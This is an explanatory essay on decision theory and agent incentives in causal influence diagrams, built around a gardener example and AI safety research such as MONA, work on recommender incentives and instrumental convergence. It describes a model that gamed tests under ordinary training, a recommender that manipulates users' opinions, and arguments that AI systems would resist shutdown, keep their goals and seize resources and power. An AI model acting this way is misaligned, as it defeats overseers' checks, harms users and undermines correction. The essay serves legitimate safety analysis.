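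The forecast passes the test because the gardener knows neither the weather nor how the grass will turn out, which leaves the path forecast ← weather → grass → utility open.

Every path from the newspaper begins with its arrow into the watering decision. A path that continues forwards to the grass or to utility is closed, because watering is the known middle of a chain. The other path is newspaper → watering ← forecast ← weather → grass. Watering is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but the forecast is the known middle of a chain and closes it. The newspaper is therefore not requisite. If the delivery boy stayed at home in bad weather, there would be an arrow from the weather to the newspaper, and the path newspaper ← weather → grass would be open.

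Dropping a useless observation also makes the decision easier to solve. The forecast and the newspaper can turn out in four combinations, and the gardener can water or not after each, so he has 16 plans to compare. Without the newspaper, he has only four plans.

### What the test guarantees

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a single decision, no test that uses only the diagram can do better than the paper's criterion. The criterion also covers variables the agent cannot currently observe, provided the decision does not affect them. To test such a variable, one adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks whether the new observation is requisite.

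The criterion is *sound*, meaning that any observation it classifies as useless has no value under any probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram. It is also *complete*, meaning that any observation it does not classify as useless has positive value under at least one such set of probabilities and utilities. Other researchers had already established soundness. Two other groups independently proved completeness after Everitt and colleagues had released a preprint.

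In d-separation, an open path between two variables means that some choice of probabilities makes one of them evidence about the other. This does not establish completeness, because evidence about utility need not help with a decision. Suppose the gardener might inherit some money, which he would value equally whether or not he had watered the lawn. News of the inheritance would change the utility he expects, but not what he should do. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in a proof that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted in 1999.

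A proof of completeness therefore has to construct a problem in which the observation changes the best act. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the simplest one, a matching game. A fair coin comes up 0 or 1, the agent names 0 or 1, and its utility is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. An agent that sees the coin always gets 1, while one that doesn't see it expects 0.5 whatever it names, so the observation is worth 0.5.

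A version of this game can be built on any diagram with one decision and a requisite observation. A directed path carries the agent's answer from the decision to a utility, and an open path between the observation and the same utility carries the correct answer. If the open path has no colliders, every node on it can copy the coin's value.

On a path with a collider, the information has to be encoded. Suppose the agent has to match a hidden coin, and can see only whether that coin and a second coin landed the same way up. This comparison is a collider because both coins affect it. By itself it is useless, because the hidden coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. If the agent also sees the second coin, it can work out the hidden one, and its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1. The forecast on a coloured card has the same structure, because the card's colour depends on both the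 forecast and the key.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, checking each observation once is not enough, because deleting one arrow can make another useless. Suppose the gardener reads the forecast at breakfast, chooses a red or a blue mug, and then decides whether to water while he can see both. The arrow from the forecast to the choice of mug passes the test at first, because the forecast is evidence about the grass and the mug could affect the grass by influencing whether he waters. But the arrow from the mug to the watering decision fails, because he can see the forecast and seeing the mug adds nothing useful. Once he deletes that arrow, his choice of mug can no longer affect anything he values, so the arrow from the forecast to the mug fails too. Useless arrows therefore have to be deleted one at a time until none is left. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen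 proved in 2000 that the order of deletion does not affect the final diagram.

Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this procedure is complete for *soluble* diagrams, meaning that if the arrow from a chance variable to a decision survives all the deletions, then there are probabilities and utilities for which that observation has positive value. A diagram is soluble if the agent can find the best rule for each later decision without knowing what rule it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition, and some forgetful agents do too. The paper applies the result to a robot that receives an order from a person before each action. The arrows from the orders survive, so a robot that does not know what is rewarded could gain by attending to them.

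The matching game is no longer enough to prove this, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. A game based on an example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) shows the difficulty and how to overcome it. A player sees a coin come up 0 or 1 and then picks cup 0 or cup 1. At the end she names a cup, and she scores a point if its number matches the coin. Seeing the coin before she picks is worthless if she can see it again before she names a cup, because she can name the matching cup whichever one she picked.

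In an extended version of this task, there is another coin under each cup. She picks a cup and looks underneath it. When she names a cup at the end, she must also call its coin to score a second point. She can be sure only of the coin she has looked at, so to score both points every time she must pick the matching cup at the start. If she sees the first coin only after picking, she will have picked the wrong cup half the time. Her best response then is to name the matching cup and guess its coin, which gives her 1.5 points on average. Her overall expectation is 1.75 points instead of 2, so seeing the first coin before picking is worth 0.25 points. For longer sequences of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues nest tasks like this inside one another and solve them from the last decision backwards.

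Their theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Someone who packs one sock today and another tomorrow, and wants them to match, does not need to remember the first, because she can decide in advance to pack only blue socks. The d-separation test does not detect this, so it keeps the arrow from the first sock to the second.

### Agents that forget

Suppose the gardener throws the forecast away after breakfast and forgets it before deciding about the lawn, but can still see his mug. He could make it a rule to choose the red mug when the forecast is for rain. Seeing the mug would then be worth 1 to him, as much as seeing the forecast. But a red mug is evidence of rain only if he knows what rule he followed at breakfast, so the diagram is not soluble. Carey and colleagues analyse a similar coin game, in which one decision-maker sees a coin and a second sees only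 what the first chose. Seeing that choice is worth 0.5 to the second, though no earlier criterion had settled whether it could be worth anything.

A different problem arises when forgetful decision-makers share a signal. Suppose two friends want to end up in the same café but can't communicate, and each passes the same traffic light. They could plan to go to one café if it is green and the other if it is red. For each friend, the light is then evidence about where the other will go, so the d-separation test keeps it. But they would do just as well if both acted as if the light were always green. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give the general argument in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. If a signal affects the result only through the decisions, the average result over all its values cannot be better than the result for its best value, so the decision-makers can always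 act as if they had seen that value.

Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger test in 2020 that detects some useless observations of this kind. One of its conditions is that, once we know the decisions and the observations the agent keeps, we would learn nothing more about the outcome from finding out which rules produced the decisions. Carey and colleagues proved that if every observation in a diagram passes the ordinary tests, and a version of this condition fails for each of them, then any of them could have value.

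They could not show that the test's other conditions are also necessary. To prove that an observation can matter, they have to construct a problem in which the agent cannot get the same information another way, and forgetful agents have many ways to get it. In one diagram they did this by adding noise, so that the agent can expect 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. When they added two more decisions to the diagram, the agent could encode the missing fact in those decisions, recover it by comparing them, and get the maximum of 11 without the observation. Bareinboim and colleagues still list a complete criterion for such problems as an open question.

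### Responding to something one never sees

The value of information is what an agent would gain by seeing a variable. A variable that the agent doesn't see can also affect a decision, as rain does when it changes the forecast. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy *responds* to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. There is a *response incentive* on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it.

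In one example, a university uses a model to predict new students' grades from their gender and high school. A student's race is assumed to affect which school the student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. Learning a student's race would not improve the predictions, because the only path from race to grades runs through the high school, which the model already uses. But if the schools differ enough that the best prediction depends on them, every optimal policy responds to race, because changing a student's race would change the school and therefore the prediction.

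The test for a response incentive is to delete the useless arrows into the decision and then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The arrow from gender goes, so there is an optimal policy that ignores gender. The path from race through the high school to the prediction remains. Hiding the high school from the model reverses both results for race:

| | Model sees the high school | Model does not see the high school |
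|---|---|---|
| Could learning race improve the predictions? | No | Yes |
| Could every optimal policy respond to race? | Yes | No |

This matters under *counterfactual fairness*, one definition of fairness, which forbids any prediction that would have changed if the student's race had been different. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate this definition exactly when there is a response incentive on race. Hiding the high school from the model removes that incentive, but it also makes any other input that correlates with race useful for prediction. In other cases a response incentive is desirable, as when designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

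Unlike the value of information, response incentives depend on which way the causal arrows point. If someone drew the arrow between the weather and the forecast backwards, the forecast would still be requisite. But the diagram would have no directed path from the weather to the watering decision, so they would wrongly conclude that the gardener need not respond to the weather.

A causal diagram can get every probability right and still omit an effect. Heckerman and Shachter (1994) show this in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side you bet on, so if the coin is not in the diagram, the probabilities do not require an arrow from the bet to winning, even though changing your bet would turn a win into a loss.

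### Effects of the decision itself

The gardener cannot look at tomorrow's grass before deciding whether to water, because tomorrow's grass depends partly on what he decides. An arrow from the grass to his decision would also create a loop in the diagram. Even a clairvoyant could tell him only what colour the grass would be if he watered and what colour if he didn't.

*Howard canonical form*, named after Ronald Howard, adds these conditional answers to the diagram as a chance variable called a *mechanism*, which specifies what would happen under each act. The act and the mechanism together determine the effect, so all the uncertainty lies in the mechanism. Since the decision does not affect the mechanism, the agent could in principle learn about it before deciding. The gardener's diagram already has this form, because the weather and his watering together determine the colour of the grass.

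Heckerman and Shachter use the example of deciding whether to smoke. Nobody can find out whether they will get lung cancer and then decide whether to smoke, if smoking affects the answer. But they could take a test of how susceptible their lung tissue is to tobacco smoke, which is evidence about the mechanism. The mechanism has four possible states, shown here with two sets of made-up probabilities:

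| Mechanism | Probability, version A | Probability, version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only if she smokes | 10% | 20% |
| Cancer only if she doesn't smoke | 0% | 10% |
| Cancer either way | 10% | 0% |
| No cancer either way | 80% | 70% |

In both versions, her chance of cancer is 20 per cent if she smokes and 10 per cent if she doesn't. Suppose she values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −20. Without further information she should not smoke, and her expected utility is −2. If she could learn the mechanism first, she would smoke unless she would get cancer if she smoked but not otherwise. Her expected utility would then be −1.1 in version A and 0.8 in version B, so the information is worth 0.9 in A and 2.8 in B.

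She could not work out which version was right even from perfect statistics on cancer among smokers and non-smokers, because nobody both smokes and doesn't smoke. Howard canonical form therefore requires judgements about probabilities that the original diagram did not need. An effect with r possible values and q combinations of causes has a mechanism with r^q states, so three values and four combinations give 81. Heckerman and Shachter think reasonable assumptions about independence can often reduce the work.

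### What a diagram leaves out

An observation that passes the test may still be worthless. Suppose the delivery boy misses 30 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones, and his absences have nothing to do with errors in the forecast. The newspaper is now a requisite observation. After a dry forecast from the 80 per cent source, a missing newspaper raises the gardener's probability of rain from 0.2 to about 0.43. After a forecast of rain, the newspaper's arrival lowers it from 0.8 to about 0.76. The probability does not cross 0.6 in either case, so he should still follow the forecast and the newspaper is worth nothing to him.

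Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results which of two incentives is stronger. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study how large the benefit of information could be when the chances are known but the payoffs are not. They use decision trees instead of influence diagrams, and look for the payoffs for which information multiplies the agent's expected payoff by the largest factor. For a choice like the gardener's, finding out whether it will rain could at most double his expected payoff, as seeing the coin does in the matching game. With his actual utilities, this information multiplies his expected payoff by only 8/6. That ratio would change if he moved the zero of his utility scale, so the measure suits payoffs with a natural zero, such as money. Berker and colleagues also proved that deciding whether the largest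 factor for perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

The method also takes the causal structure as given. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph, but someone must first supply the graph and identify the variables that contribute value of their own. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem for an AI system's designers, because many of the causal relationships follow from their design choices. They add that diagrams represent causal relationships that change over time poorly.

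When the gardener is unsure whether one chance variable affects another, it is safer to draw the arrow. If he draws an arrow from the weather to the newspaper when there is no such influence, he will fail to rule the newspaper out, but the calculation will still show that it is worthless. If he leaves out an arrow that should be there, he may ignore something that would have changed his mind. However, a diagram with every possible arrow would rule out nothing.

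## When influence over something is worth having

If the gardener could find out for certain whether it will rain, his expected payoff would rise from 6 to 8. If he could make it rain, he would always do so, leave the lawn alone and get 10. He is indifferent to rain in itself, but the ability to cause it would be worth 4 to him, twice as much as perfect information about it.

Ross Shachter introduced a measure of this kind in 1986. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, explain it with an imaginary wizard, a counterpart to Howard's clairvoyant. The *value of control* is the most an agent should pay the wizard to decide how a variable behaves. In units of utility:

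Value of control = max EU(policy and rule for the variable) − max EU(policy alone)

A policy gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. The rule for the variable can fix it at one value or make it depend on anything with an arrow into it in the diagram.

### Rain, the forecast and the newspaper

| What the gardener can control | Expected utility without control | Expected utility with control | Value of control |
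|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, when he has no forecast | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Rain, when he has the 80% forecast | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| How the 80% forecast responds to the weather | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Whether the newspaper arrives | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Having the forecast makes full power over rain less valuable, because the gardener already does better with the forecast than he would with neither. But the forecast can make a weaker power more valuable. Suppose the wizard can only raise the chance of rain from 50 to 55 per cent. Without a forecast, the gardener would water anyway, so this is worth nothing to him. If he has the forecast and it stays as accurate as before, his expected utility rises from 7 to 7.22, because rain is slightly more likely and the forecast usually lets him take advantage of it.

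The wizard could control the forecast in two ways. One is to make it always right, which would raise the gardener's expected utility to 8. The other is to make it always predict rain, which is the forecast the gardener most likes to read. The forecast would then give him no information about the weather, and his expected utility would return to 6.

Shachter and Heckerman call the value of fixing a variable at its best setting the *value of do*, after the notation for interventions in Judea Pearl's causal models. Their example is a company that reads a forecast of demand before deciding how much stock to hold. They say that fixing the forecast at "highest demand" has zero value, since the company would learn nothing about real demand. But if the company had been relying on the forecast, fixing it would be a loss, as it is for the gardener. Improving the forecast's quality is worth something,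 at most as much as clairvoyance about demand.

All these figures assume that the wizard changes nothing else directly. Shachter and Heckerman recall W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Likewise, rain that came with enough hail to ruin the grass would not be worth 4 to the gardener.

### Why influence is easier to trace than information

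The gardener's expected utility rises to 8 when he reads a forecast of rain, but stays at 6 if he pays the wizard to print the same words. The arrow runs from the weather to the forecast, so reading the forecast gives him evidence about the weather, but changing the forecast does not affect the weather.

Ronald Howard suggested a passive measure, the *value of revelation*, which is how much better off an agent would be if it observed that a variable had taken its best value. For rain, this equals the value of control, because the gardener can expect 10 whether he causes the rain or learns that it is coming. The two differ for income tax, because someone who can choose to pay no tax keeps more money, while someone who learns that they will pay no tax has probably lost their job. Shachter and Heckerman prove that the values of do, control and revelation are equal if nothing in the diagram affects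 the variable, or if its causes tell us nothing more about utility once we know the variable. Tax fails the second condition because income affects both the tax and the money left over.

Influence runs only forwards along the arrows, so we can find where control might be valuable by following them. We first delete the useless arrows into the decision, as in the test for a response incentive, and then look for a directed path from the variable to utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that control of the variable is valuable under at least one set of probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram if and only if there is such a path.

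The weather has a directed path to utility through the grass, and the forecast has one through the watering decision. The newspaper seems to have one too, through watering and then the grass. Shachter's 1986 condition required only that some directed path lead to utility, so it could not rule out that influence over the newspaper is worth having. The newer test deletes the newspaper's arrow into the decision because the newspaper is not a requisite observation, which leaves it no path to utility. No matter how the wizard arranged the deliveries, the gardener would still have a best plan that ignored them.

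Here the wizard cannot add arrows to the diagram. Making the newspaper arrive only on wet days would add an arrow from the weather to the newspaper, and its arrival would then be a perfect forecast.

### Using a decision to control something

The value of control is a poor guide to what an agent will try to affect, because even things the agent cannot affect can have it. The gardener would gain a lot from controlling the rain, but watering the lawn does not change the weather. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which could always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if no move would cause that.

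Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a narrower concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change expected utility, the agent's influence on that variable matters to how well it does. The formal condition is:

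E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent has observed, d is some act it could choose, and X_d is the value X would have if the agent chose d. On both sides, the agent otherwise follows an optimal policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the two sides differ under every optimal policy.

The gardener without a forecast waters and has an expected utility of 6. To test the grass, we change the copy of his decision that acts through the grass to "don't water" and leave the other copy at "water". He still has the bother of watering, which subtracts 4, but the grass is green only if it rains, so his expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. This differs from 6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the grass. To test the rain, we change the copy that acts through the rain instead. His expected utility stays at 6 because watering has no effect on rain,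 so there is no such incentive on the rain.

This incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. The grass is on such a path, but the weather, the forecast and the newspaper are not, because the watering decision does not affect them.

### A recommender and its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to an AI system that chooses which posts to show a user to get as many clicks as possible. The user starts with certain opinions, and the system has a model of those opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, but they can also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on.

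The system could benefit from controlling any of these variables, including the user's original opinions, which it cannot alter. But it has instrumental control incentives only on the clicks and on the user's opinions after seeing the posts. For instance, if emotional people's clicks are easier to predict, the system could do better by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the system's score, so those opinions would no longer be on a path from the posts to utility. The system would still have a reason to choose posts that suit the user. The predictions must leave out the effects of earlier posts, so the designers might train the model to predict how many clicks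 each post would get if the system offered it by itself.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a version that counts the clicks the user would have made after seeing only posts that do not change anyone's opinions. No experiment can observe these clicks directly, because the user has already seen other posts. Carey notes that designers can sometimes estimate them from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour, but only with further assumptions about how opinions change.

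### What an agent is aiming at

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something without trying to bring it about. Suppose we draw the bother of watering as a separate variable between the decision and utility. If the gardener could water with no more bother than not watering, he would get 10 instead of 6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the bother, even though he would gladly avoid it. We need an account of intention to separate what he is aiming at from what he puts up with.

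*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. One of the paper's cases is the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander does not intend the man's death, because the bystander would still pull the lever to save the five if the man were going to die either way.

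In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. If the trolley were going to hit him and stop anyway, the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever. So on this account, the bystander intends the trolley to hit him. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this variant.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the idea. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other act would make that act at least as good as the one it chose. If the grass were going to be green anyway, leaving the lawn alone would be worth 10 to the gardener, more than the 6 he gets from watering, so he intends the grass to be green. If he were going to have the bother anyway, leaving the lawn alone would be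 worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so he would still water, which makes the bother a side effect.

The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. The gardener intentionally makes the grass green on dry days. On wet days the grass would have been green without him, so a guarantee that it will be green on those days would give him no reason to change his decision, and he does not intentionally cause it to be green.

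Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending a particular outcome can go wrong when the best outcome is one the agent cannot cause. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gets its reward when a user watches a video. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, which gives the algorithm an even better result, although it can do nothing to cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy, so their definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm intends only the viewing that its choice of video brings about.

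Ward and colleagues proved that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same diagram test. In both cases, the outcome must be on a directed path from the decision to utility. But the same diagram can give different results for particular probabilities and utilities, as it does for the gardener's bother. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him who loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

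Carey points out that we could also run the comparison in the other direction, starting with the best act and taking away its influence on the variable. If the gardener waters but the grass turns out as it would have without watering, he gets 1, which is worse than the 5 he would get from leaving the lawn alone. Watering is therefore the better choice only because it influences the grass. Carey calls this *subtractive intent*, and the earlier kind *additive intent*. The grass passes both tests and the bother fails both. The subtractive test is closer to the instrumental control incentive, which requires only that his payoff without that influence differ from 6.

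Ward and colleagues also propose inferring a system's intentions by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system then behaves differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin could not fully explain its behaviour. In another case, the language model GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised chewing an aspirin, which suggests that it had been aiming to get an ambulance called.

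The method works only if guaranteeing the outcome does not also change something else that the system responds to. For example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 likely refused because the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about, but the method would imply that it had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives.

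### Side effects on things outside the objective

Changing the recommender's objective removes its reason to influence opinions, but its posts may still influence them. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, points out that the diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the user's later opinions. The changed system ignores that arrow when it chooses posts.

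Carey introduced the *impact incentive* to cover such effects. To define it, we choose a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would move it more than the threshold distance from its baseline value in at least one possible situation.

Suppose that when the gardener waters the lawn he also wets the garden path. The state of the path affects nothing he values, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. But without a forecast his best plan is to water, which leaves the path wet on dry days. There is therefore an impact incentive on the path if the baseline is leaving the lawn alone, but not if the baseline is watering every day.

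In a diagram, a variable can have an impact incentive when it and some utility are both downstream of the decision. The variable does not have to affect that utility, so impact incentives are possible for every variable that could have an instrumental control incentive, and for some others.

Carey argues that aims and side effects call for different remedies. With a *path-specific objective*, like the recommender's changed objective, a system ignores its influence through a particular variable. Users can still develop new interests, including ones they pick up from the posts. An *impact measure* penalizes the system when a variable moves away from a baseline, which gives the system a new reason to control that variable. That would be inappropriate if we wanted people's opinions to develop freely, but it might be appropriate if other people were using the platform to push users towards political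 extremism.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

Another way to remove an instrumental control incentive is to stop later results from counting in an agent's choices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to maximize its current and future rewards together, so the system may learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if its designers would object.

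Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), each action earns only an immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The gardener would be in a similar position if his employer paid him every evening for how the lawn looked, plus a bonus for any work she expected to help in future. He would have a reason to sow grass seed if she approved of it, but no reason to carry out a secret plan whose benefits would come next month.

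Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at a given step, an ordinary system has instrumental control incentives on its environment's state and its rewards, both at that step and at every later one. A MONA system has them only on the state, the immediate reward and the approval at that step. The proof follows from the diagrams, because in MONA's diagram no directed path leads from later states or rewards to the quantity that training maximizes for the current action.

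In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it got lower scores during training, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

The theorem does not rule out an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, so the gardener would still have a reason to charm his employer. It also does not rule out a single harmful action that earns a high reward immediately. MONA may also prevent a system from learning excellent strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

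### When the single-agent test misleads

So far, each diagram has had one agent making one decision. When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. In an example from Carey, a lock opens when someone dials 9 twice. An agent that dials 9 first has a reason to control the second digit, but an agent that dials 8 first does not. We can still use the one-decision test to rule out incentives by treating the other decisions as chance variables. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the agent does at those decisions.

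A harder case arises when another part of the system also learns. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. Training teaches the actor to get high scores and the critic to predict the actual rewards of actions. The actor's actions change the state of the environment, but the state is not on the path from an action to its score. Under the single-agent test, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward.

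Suppose the gardener's employer pays him according to a list of jobs worth doing, and she made the list by learning which jobs keep the grass green. The list alone determines what he earns, so the grass is not on the path from his watering to his pay. But if watering stopped making the grass green, she would revise the list and he would stop watering. A diagram that treats the list as fixed leaves out this connection.

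Carey shows that the result can depend on which part of a system we call the agent. A *Q-learner* estimates the reward each action will bring and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the state that follows its action. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on that state is only a side effect. The system behaves the same way in both cases, and any harm it causes may be just as well optimized for getting reward.

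The same problem can affect MONA. Farquhar and colleagues found that when the overseer's approval depended on the results of past actions, a system could again learn harmful multi-step plans, even though training still rewarded each action only for its immediate score. The approval reflected later results, much as the employer's list reflects the state of the grass. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system would adapt to the imagined change.

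## Means that serve many different ends

The gardener has an instrumental control incentive on the grass only because he wants it green. A neighbour who wanted a vegetable patch would have no such incentive, but more water, more money and another year of life would help both of them. If some things are useful to almost anyone, we can predict that an agent will want them without knowing what it values.

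Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same means. A system that cared only about the number of paperclips would expect fewer of them if someone destroyed it or changed its goal, and more if it had more resources. It would therefore try to survive, keep its goal and gather resources, although it valued none of these in itself. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turns this into a general claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals, called *convergent instrumental goals*, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

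### Taking resources from places the agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the argument as a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent acts in every region at each step. Some actions require resources, such as energy or equipment, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. If every state of a region has the same utility, the agent is indifferent to that region in itself.

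Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from such a region if the agent can extract them, recover whatever resources it used to do so, and use the gains to achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could.

They illustrate this with regions made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and use that unit to flip another bit. Suppose a lawn reads 000 and a wood reads 111. The agent starts with no energy, gets 1 point for each 1 in the lawn, and is indifferent to the wood. If it leaves the wood alone, it can earn at most 1 point, by burning one bit of the lawn to flip another. If it burns the whole wood, it can flip all three bits of the lawn and earn 3.

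If the agent cared only a little about the wood, it would still burn some or all of it. If each 1 in the wood were worth 0.25 points, the agent would burn all three bits. At 0.6 points it would burn one bit, and it would be sure to spare the whole wood only if each bit there were worth more than 1 point.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, so it is more or less omniscient, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. Other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. Unlike the gardener, who minds the bother of watering, the agent cannot mind the work of fetching resources, because its utility depends only on how the regions end up.

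This last assumption affects the model's conclusions about people. Some critics of Omohundro had suggested that a powerful AI system would leave humanity alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the system would take the Earth's resources too, unless stripping the Earth used up more resources than it yielded. That is right for an agent whose only reason to hold back is the resources it would use up, but a real agent might have other reasons.

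### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that does not depend on a particular environment. He considers any finite series of choices and chance events. A plan for the whole series gives each final outcome some probability, so it is a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

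The gardener's problem has three outcomes. Without a forecast, he can use only the first two plans below or mix them by tossing a coin. The forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time makes the other two possible.

| Plan | Green, no bother | Green, bother | Brown, no bother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never water | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Water only after a dry forecast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
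| Water only after a forecast of rain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The forecast therefore gives him more power in Tarsney's sense. Free information never removes a lottery, a point that Tarsney relates to Good's theorem.

Now suppose we know nothing about the gardener's tastes. He might enjoy watering or prefer his grass brown. Tarsney represents this ignorance with a *random agent*, whose utilities come from a probability distribution. The distribution favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally. The agent maximizes expected utility and breaks ties at random.

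Tarsney proves that if one position offers all the lotteries of another plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. Having the extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off. For some utilities, one of the extra lotteries is better than all the old ones, and it stays better if those utilities change slightly. There is therefore a positive probability that a random agent has such utilities, and every agent who does chooses the larger set. The rest are indifferent and split evenly between the two positions.

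The strength of the tendency depends on how the utilities are distributed. Suppose each of the three is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The forecast helps an agent only if the agent's utility for "green, bother" is between 20 and 80 per cent of the way from its utility for one of the other outcomes to its utility for the other. "Green, bother" ranks second for a third of agents, and 60 per cent of those place it within that range, so the forecast helps 20 per cent of all agents. The other 80 per cent are indifferent and toss a coin, so half of them take the forecast.

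| What the agent is offered instead of no forecast | Agents that gain by it | Agents that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% forecast | 20% | 60% |
| Certain knowledge of whether it will rain | 33% | 67% |
| The power to decide whether it rains | 67% | 83% |

Much of the last column comes from coin tosses. If the forecast had even a tiny price, the 80 per cent of agents it does not help would refuse it. But some of the others would pay for it, and Tarsney stresses that his results also show agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

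### Other ways to define power

An agent that can decide whether it rains can get any of the three outcomes for certain. Tarsney calls this *absolute power*. A third of the agents in the table still gain nothing from it, because their favourite outcome is green grass with the bother of watering, which they can already get. If the alternative to absolute power were an equal chance of each outcome, absolute power would benefit every agent that was not indifferent between all three. The equal lottery lies strictly inside the larger set, so an agent can always shift some probability towards the outcome it prefers. Tarsney proves that in all such cases a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1.

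These definitions apply only when one set of lotteries contains the other. This is rare, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, on the grounds that how much power an agent has should not depend on which outcomes it can bring about.

| The more powerful position has | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
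| All the other's lotteries and some more | Chooses it more often than not |
| The other's lotteries strictly inside its own set | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | Chooses it at least half the time |
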